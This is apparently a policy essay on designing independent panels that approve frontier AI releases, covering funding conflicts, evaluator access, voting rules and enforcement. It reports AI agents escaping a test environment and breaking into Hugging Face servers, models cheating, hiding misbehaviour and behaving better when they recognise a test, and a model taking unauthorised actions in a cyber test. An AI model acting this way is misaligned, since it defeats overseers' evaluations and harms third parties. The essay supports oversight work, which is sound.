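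Paying for accuracy is harder still, because for many of the worst dangers there is no known correct answer to check a reviewer's judgment against. One substitute is to plant a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An outside body could similarly give reviewers a model it had secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations, or a safety file with an important test missing. A reviewer who approved either one would reveal carelessness or bias without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

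The audits in Gujarat were also backed by a regulator that could punish plants. About 10% of the plants that submitted audits during the experiment had lost water or electricity as a punishment at least once in the year before it. An honest report to an AI panel has a comparable effect only if the panel's refusal binds the developer. Otherwise, better reviews may just leave developers better informed when they release the same models.

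### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a conflict of interest like that of the auditors in Gujarat, but with much more money at stake. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to grade them. The agencies used the top grade, triple-A, to tell investors that a loss was very unlikely. A bank that disliked the grade it expected from one agency could take the deal to another.

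The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A that year, 83% were later downgraded.

This figure alone does not prove that the fees caused the bad grades. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could also have made. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise separate the causes better. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency charged the companies it graded, and the other charged investors. The gap between their grades was wider where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single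 agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

The second result suggests an inexpensive reform for a release panel. The people who negotiate fees and access with developers should not be the people who judge the models. New York's attorney general tried another partial remedy in 2008 by getting the agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. Upfront payment removes the reward for a favourable verdict on the current deal, but the client can still take its next deal to another agency.

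### Ethics boards for hire

In the United States, a board must approve most medical research on people before it begins. Many of these boards belong to universities or hospitals, but some are companies that charge the sponsor of the study. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a test of the commercial boards. GAO staff invented a medical device company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. They sent the plan to three boards. Two turned it down as too dangerous, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

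A test of three boards with one invented study is weak evidence of how often real boards fail. Two of the boards refused the study even though they also depended on fees. But a real sponsor would have needed only one approval and could have ignored the refusals. Suppose each board has a one in ten chance of approving a dangerous study by honest mistake. A sponsor who can try five boards then has a 41% chance of getting it approved. Over time, the boards that make this mistake most often will also get the most business.

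A developer that can choose among several panels can pick the most lenient one. It should therefore have to name its panel before the review begins and disclose whether any panel has already refused to approve the same model. An industry-wide body removes this choice if the developer cannot leave it for a more lenient competitor.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

The best-known evaluators of frontier models have avoided the rating agencies' business model to different degrees. METR, a nonprofit, relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so an evaluator of its size can evidently operate without developers' fees, at least while donors remain interested.

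METR has also become stricter about donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, within limits. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, she listed this and the free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users and developers, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations. A separate team would build safety products, starting with tools to monitor AI agents, and Apollo could end up selling these tools to the developers it evaluates. Separating the teams helps, but both still belong to a company that would suffer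 if it lost a large customer.

Other organisations mix their sources of income. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, such as Google. The research nonprofit FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers to avoid subsidising private companies.

FAR.AI has a point, because when a charity tests a product for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, donors pay a cost the company could easily bear. But a direct fee recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A common pool would meet both concerns, because developers would pay without choosing whom they paid. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a pool, an AI Assessment Fund financed by the frontier companies. The Frontier Model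 Forum, an association of the same companies, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. This would get the fund started quickly, but if the Forum also chose which evaluators received grants, the developers would regain much of the influence they had given up.

### Access and the right to publish

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator can depend on a developer even when the developer doesn't pay it. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version it called "railfree", along with the model's unedited reasoning and reports of incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary.

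METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of that check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, but defended it as a useful step that a more formal arrangement might have slowed.

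METR also depended on OpenAI for evidence. It relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had noticed the model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. If a later model showed no such behaviour, it might be safer or just better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-launch test could not distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

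Developers have begun to allow some of that. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR published the result in March 2026. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, followed in October. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

Evaluators can also criticise a developer in print and keep working with it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It published both its original review and a version updated for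 Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. It later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn.

Publishing both versions takes almost no effort and shows what changed after the developer saw the first. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if METR had found an unreleased model dangerous.

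According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. This reassures developers, but it also means that most of METR's staff can't check their colleagues' judgement. Developers have some reason for caution. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

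### Proposals for guaranteed access

A Frontier Model Forum technical report (2025) describes member companies' practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. By September 2026 several developers had offered to give up some of this discretion. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for teams with "employee-like access" who could check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Apollo Research also argues that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

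A legal right of entry would do more for the panel's independence than a developer's promise of access, since the developer could not withdraw it after a bad report. But evaluators who use that right to spend months in a developer's offices would get to know the people whose work they judge, and might come to see a delayed launch as those people do. Rotating evaluators every year or so would limit this, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

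Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have plenty of expertise and no wish to please the company under review. But they would benefit from finding fault and would see a competitor's product early. Their findings would be more useful as a list of possible dangers for a neutral panel to check than as votes on whether to release the model.

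Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find. Her objection applies less to a binding panel, which can block a launch until the developer fixes the problem.

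### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even reviewers who are allowed into a developer's offices depend on employees to explain the logs and tell them which results were worrying. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile this source of information can be. In July the company had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

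On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say which information was involved. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust.

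The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he was given no further details. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

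Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without seeing the policy, the messages and the record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Chan reports no complaint from METR about the exchanges.

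Whoever was right, other employees now have reason to ask a lawyer before answering an outside evaluator's questions, or to answer as briefly as possible, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing rules for talking to evaluators. For example, staff might be allowed to discuss any test result with an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but not to hand over model weights or customers' data. Such rules would also protect the company's real secrets, because staff would know exactly what they were. If an employee were accused of breaking the rules, someone outside the management chain could hear the case.

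California's law on frontier developers protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant responsibility inside the company. It does not list private evaluators among those recipients, so employees who speak to a panel would need separate protection, in a contract or a new law.

### What the remedies cost

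The table compares the main remedies by the dependence they reduce and by what they cost.

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled flat fees | Money | Developers must agree on shares and pay for reviews of rivals' models |
| Assignment by lot | Future work, and money if the fee is fixed | Enough qualified reviewers, all of them trusted with every developer's secrets |
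| Fixed terms | Future work, until the term is nearly over | Nobody can quickly replace a poor reviewer |
| Guaranteed access | Access | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
| Legal protection for reviewers and staff | Access to what employees know; fear of reprisals for publishing | A new law or a carefully drafted contract, and some risk of shielding careless leaks |
| Right to publish | Publication | Some embarrassment, and a quick way to remove dangerous details |
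| Non-industry money for writing standards | Money, where the rules are made | Modest sums, but donors and governments can stop giving |

A pool is vulnerable to losing its largest contributor. If three developers pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million a year, the first can halve the panel's budget by leaving. Requiring two years' notice, or payment in advance as with the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, gives the panel time to find other money. Fees should also cover the full cost of the work. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice the usual price, which was too low to cover an honest audit.

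If a review costs $2 million and the panel handles ten models a year, repeating a fifth of each review would raise the annual cost from $20 million to $24 million, and repeating every review in full would raise it to $40 million. Charging developers by revenue instead of by model would keep this affordable for smaller ones.

A right to publish is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The contract could give the developer ten days to propose cuts, limit those cuts to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and send disagreements to an arbitrator. The panel would publish its verdict regardless and say how much it had removed. METR had only an informal understanding of this kind with OpenAI, which such a contract would have put in writing.

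Which remedy to adopt first depends on the reviewer. Pooled fees would do little for METR, which takes no money from developers but needs access and the freedom to publish. A panel whose members are paid by the industry also needs access and the freedom to publish, but it should start with pooled fees and selection by lot, because the failures in Gujarat began with plants choosing and paying their own auditors.

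Outside funding is most useful for writing the standards, because a threshold set too high affects every model later measured against it, while a biased review affects only one. Writing thresholds also costs far less than testing models, so a foundation or a government could pay for all of it and leave the developers to finance the reviews. But outside donors have opinions too. Several of METR's supporters, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI, and a developer might reasonably suspect that standards written with their money would err towards caution. Drawing on several kinds of donor and publishing the drafts for developers and critics to challenge would make such a slant easier to notice.

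## Reviewing a model and reaching a verdict

A panel with independent members and secure funding can still reach a bad verdict. It might test a different version of the model from the one customers get, run out of time, or mistake a pass on a weak test for proof of safety. The developer and the panel should agree on a procedure before the first model arrives, because a developer that is losing an argument about a launch will be tempted to dispute the rules too.

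### The review board proposed in 2022

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford University, set out the first full design for an AI review board. The board would advise on which outside researchers should get access to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It would not review launches to customers.

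A developer would first list the models it could share and the research it thought most urgent. A researcher would apply in two or three pages, setting out the aim, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks. The board's chairs would assign the application to at least three reviewers, including the developer, who could question the researcher and negotiate over access. The chairs would then recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision, and the wider research community would know if it departed from the recommendation.

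Liang and colleagues wanted each decision to cover one researcher, one purpose, one model and one form of access at a particular time, with general norms developing from many such cases. A release panel can copy this approach by approving a named version of a model, with named safeguards, for a named group of users. The rest of the procedure is not thorough enough for a launch. Three reviewers can judge a three-page research plan, and a mistake gives one researcher access he or she shouldn't have, but a mistaken launch can reach millions of people.

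Nobody appears to have set up the board. Six weeks after the 2022 proposal, the Stanford center Liang directed was concentrating on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022). The center later produced an index of how open developers are about their models, and Stanford HAI announced an advisory board for that index. Rob Reich, who helped write the proposal, has since advised California on carrying out its frontier AI transparency law, according to Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page.

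The proposal relied on developers to volunteer. It offered them feedback, help from outside researchers and some relief from deciding alone. This may not have been enough to persuade them, since they could already choose their own research partners.

### What the developer submits and what the panel tests

Developers already assemble much of the evidence a panel would need. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, covers experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests, and uplift trials. Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

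Outside reviewers rely heavily on what the developer gives them. For its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores from 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, but only to complement the other evidence. A panel can't tell from the reported scores whether the developer left out a test that went badly. The developer should therefore list every safety test it started on the model, including those it abandoned.

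It should also identify exactly which model the panel is reviewing. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Reviewers have to start before a model is finished to report by launch day, so the panel needs a list of everything the developer changed afterwards and enough time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

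METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, which is not long. It had the same period to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks (METR, 2026). It warned that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. A release panel would have to do both. Even the 30 days that Demis Hassabis has suggested for reviews by an industry-wide body would be tight. The review period should start only when the file is complete, and restart if the developer makes a major change to the model.

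### Tests that are too easy

A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the model fails the test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

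An earlier Mythos model had already strained METR's methods. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a panel's threshold were 24 hours, it could not determine from that result whether the model was above or below it.

When tests run out, evaluators turn to expert opinion. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task on which the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up in one experimental setup, against a threshold of 100-fold. The judgement that the model could not work as an autonomous researcher then depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, the same survey that METR criticised. Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute for tests, but a poor one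 when all the experts work for the developer. A panel should keep some money for writing harder tests, and retire a test once most new models pass it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a hard test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could spot tests. They collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

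This shows what models can do when someone asks them directly. They may not wonder about it unprompted, or may wonder and carry on as before. The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed:

- *Safer when suspicious.* *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But in one episode a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, and then poured the liquid anyway.
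- *Less cheating when told.* In a quick experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, so the result is tentative.
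- *Worse in tests.* Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' handling of warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions.

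Experiments that directly change a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

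So a panel needs to know how the particular model reacts when it recognises a test, rather than marking every good result down by a fixed amount. Developers don't always report this. Anthropic's investigators examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse than it would be in real use, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

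Experts can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. After Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a British government test, newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A panel would have good reason to approve the newer models only if the improvement came from better training.

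Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. A panel could also ask the developer to run the important tests several times, telling the model something different about their purpose each time. The panel can trust the results more if they change little, but if they vary widely it should give more weight to records of the model's conduct in monitored real work.

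### How much proof to require

The evidence will often be inconclusive, so the panel has to decide in advance whether the developer must show that a model is safe enough or objectors must show that it is dangerous. For example, a test too easy to reveal the model's limits would count against release under the first rule but allow it under the second. Requiring the developer to make the case seems right, since it has the model, the staff and the computers, and can run more tests if the first results are unclear.

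The panel should also say what result would change its verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's decisions about its thresholds "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days when the same exercise used Opus 5.5. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. He rejected the company's conclusion on automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

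Setting a numerical threshold before the tests makes a bad result harder to explain away. The threshold may turn out to be wrong, so the panel should be free to depart from it if it publishes its reasons.

### Counting the votes

The next example is illustrative. Suppose a panel has seven members, each of whom judges a model correctly 70% of the time, whether it is safe or unsafe. If they judge independently, the chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least four are:

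35(0.7⁴ × 0.3³) + 21(0.7⁵ × 0.3²) + 7(0.7⁶ × 0.3) + 0.7⁷ = 0.874

If each of seven members is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. But members who read the same file are not independent. Suppose that in half of the cases a shared piece of evidence, such as one test result, makes all seven vote alike. In those cases the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one member, so its overall accuracy is 78.7%, halfway between the two figures. Appointing more members would not help in those cases.

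Now suppose the panel reviews 100 models, 5 of them unsafe, and its members are independent again. The table shows the average results for different voting rules.

| Objections needed to stop a model | Unsafe models stopped, out of 5 | Safe models stopped, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0 | 87 |
| Three | 4.9 | 34 |
| Four (a majority) | 4.4 | 12 |
| Five | 3.2 | 3 |

If the panel needs three objections to stop a model instead of four, it stops about 0.5 more unsafe models and about 22 more safe ones. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 44 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. The ratio is high because the two rules differ only when exactly three of the seven members object, and a model with that result has only about a 2% chance of being unsafe, since unsafe models are rare in this example.

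By the same reasoning, requiring five objections is better than requiring a majority only if an unsafe release is less than about 8 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. A panel that chooses a majority rule therefore treats an unsafe release as between 8 and 44 times as harmful. The right ratio depends on the kind of release. Requiring a majority to object may be enough when the developer can withdraw access later, but three objections could reasonably stop it from publishing the weights.

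Changing the voting rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas more independent judgement reduces both. When half of the cases depend on shared evidence, a majority stops only 3.9 of the 5 unsafe models, and 20 of the safe ones instead of 12. Members could write down their verdicts before they meet, and some could examine separate tests instead of the same summary. They should still talk afterwards, because one member may have noticed a mistake that the others missed. Recording votes before and after the discussion would show whether it changed anyone's mind.

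### Publishing the verdict and hearing appeals

The panel should publish the model version it reviewed, the kind of access it approved, the vote, and the reasons on both sides. The losing side's reasons are especially useful later because they show which warnings the majority heard and rejected.

In the example, a majority rule stops about 16 models, and 12 of them are safe, so developers need a way to appeal. To appeal, a developer should have to bring new evidence, change the model or its safeguards, or point to a mistake in the review, because a second independent majority vote alone would raise an unsafe model's chance of passing at least once from about 13% to about 24%. Different members should hear the appeal if there are enough qualified people.

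Developers will appeal refusals but never approvals. If nobody else can appeal, every successful appeal will lead to a release. An employee or an outside researcher with serious new evidence should therefore be able to ask the panel to reopen an approval.

### Changes after approval

A panel approves a model together with its safeguards, but developers keep changing both. After first publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the safeguards that cover work on building frontier language models, which now switch the user to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about an earlier version of those safeguards. The change may have been an improvement, but a panel's approval of the first version would have applied to safeguards that were no longer in use.

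Sending every such change back to the full panel would overload it. The developer could report small changes and ask for a new review when it retrains the model, loosens a safeguard or admits a new group of users. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic decided to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, a change that a panel would probably want to vote on.

New evidence can also emerge about a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Each approval should therefore have an expiry date, and the panel should review the model again sooner if there is a serious incident.

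### Harm before any release

A panel that reviews a model just before public launch may be too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. Inside the company, a model may work on research code and on the systems that train its successors. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, and a panel could take part in that review.

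Testing can cause harm too. In the British test of Mythos 5, the institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Allowing internet access was the institute's standard practice in cyber tests at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

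Requiring a full review before any employee uses a model would be impractical, because staff find many of its faults by using it. A short early review could instead cover whether the computing environment is secure, who monitors the model, and what would make the developer switch it off. The panel should apply the same conditions to its own tests.

### A biosecurity board changes its mind

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has shown how a second review can work. In autumn 2011 it examined two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, one by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. In December, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications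 in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, the board recommended withholding key details because someone might use them to make a dangerous virus.

In February 2012 the researchers presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting and then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It questioned both researchers and heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, after some scientific clarifications.

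The majority thought that the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that they did, and that the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority doubted that existing surveillance could use them soon. If a third of the members had been enough to block publication, Fouchier's paper would have been blocked.

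Outsiders can't tell exactly what changed the majority's mind, because the papers, the data and the security information had all changed since the first review. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the board now better understood the public health benefits. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the board's published reasons partly support it. The board also said reviewers should catch such dangers early in the research, rather than when a paper is ready to publish.

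The government had appointed the board, called the second meeting and kept the final decision. The board advised the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary (NSABB, 2012), and the secretary accepted its advice in April. An industry-appointed panel that reversed a refusal would find it harder to convince the public that it did so because of new evidence, since the company that wanted the reversal would have helped choose the members.

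## Making the verdict bind

A developer that has agreed to obey a panel can still launch a model the panel rejected, or leave the scheme just before the vote. In the two-company release game, each company gained by breaking the agreement unless the penalty was larger than the extra profit. Private bodies can threaten several kinds of penalty, but most of these penalties work only under conditions that AI developers may not meet.

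### What private penalties can do

A contract lets the panel ask a court to forbid a launch, which is worth far more than compensation afterwards because compensation cannot undo the launch. Compensation is also hard to set. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but usually not if its purpose is to punish. When a developer ignores its panel, most of the harm falls on other people, so the panel would struggle to justify a large sum as its own loss. A company panel that is only a committee of the developer can't sue it. The contract also needs a long notice period, perhaps a year, during which a departing developer must still obey the panel.

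Expelling a developer from the scheme is a penalty only if people outside it care about membership. Otherwise, the developer saves its fees and can launch whatever it likes. Publicizing an adverse verdict is easier and faster, and it can hurt a company whose customers, investors or staff would mind. But the developer can publish its own experts' opposite opinion the same day, and few customers could tell who was right about a technical test.

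Insurers could charge more for a model without the panel's pass. Suppose again that waiting costs a developer $3 million a week, and that the extra premium is $12 million. The developer will wait if it expects a pass within four weeks. Otherwise it will pay the extra premium. Refusing to insure the model is a stronger threat, but a very large company can bear most losses itself, so it can go without insurance unless the law or its customers require a policy.

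Customers could refuse to buy models that lack a pass. Suppose a model would bring in $100 million in its first three months, 40% of it from hospitals, banks and government offices that have adopted this rule. Launching without a pass would still earn the developer $60 million in that time, while waiting would earn it nothing. The rule would deter the developer more if those customers also refused to buy its next model.

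### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). No law requires operators to join, but they have remained members continuously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, counted 27 members in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The operators oversee INPO, but they gave it the authority to press any of them to change.

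Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team compares the plant with criteria that the operators helped to write, and INPO rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating.

Those colleagues have money at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, operators must help pay for an accident at any plant once the damage exceeds a first layer of insurance. One insurer, owned by the utilities, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). It considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The nuclear commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO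 would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is scornful of the federal regulator and keen to credit the industry, but he is probably right here, because a plant that loses the only insurer cannot turn to another.

INPO also has a regulator behind it. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure worked only after the regulator, the NRC, had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that top management was at fault, and the leading executives soon left.

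American reactors did become more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. INPO's supporters credit it with much of this improvement, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and owners had a financial interest in keeping reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare with its members. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

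An AI body could copy INPO's inspections more easily than the conditions INPO worked under. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to the utility that had criticised it. An AI developer that delays a model may lose its customers within weeks. AI developers also have no common insurer and no duty to pay for one another's accidents. A legislature could create such a duty, which would give each developer a reason to care whether its rivals obeyed the panel.

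In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The American chemical industry tried to police itself without a regulator, an insurer or inspectors. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made all its members adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, so a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement, for example, by using less paper in its offices.

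Members assessed their own progress once a year, and each company's chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* was published in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

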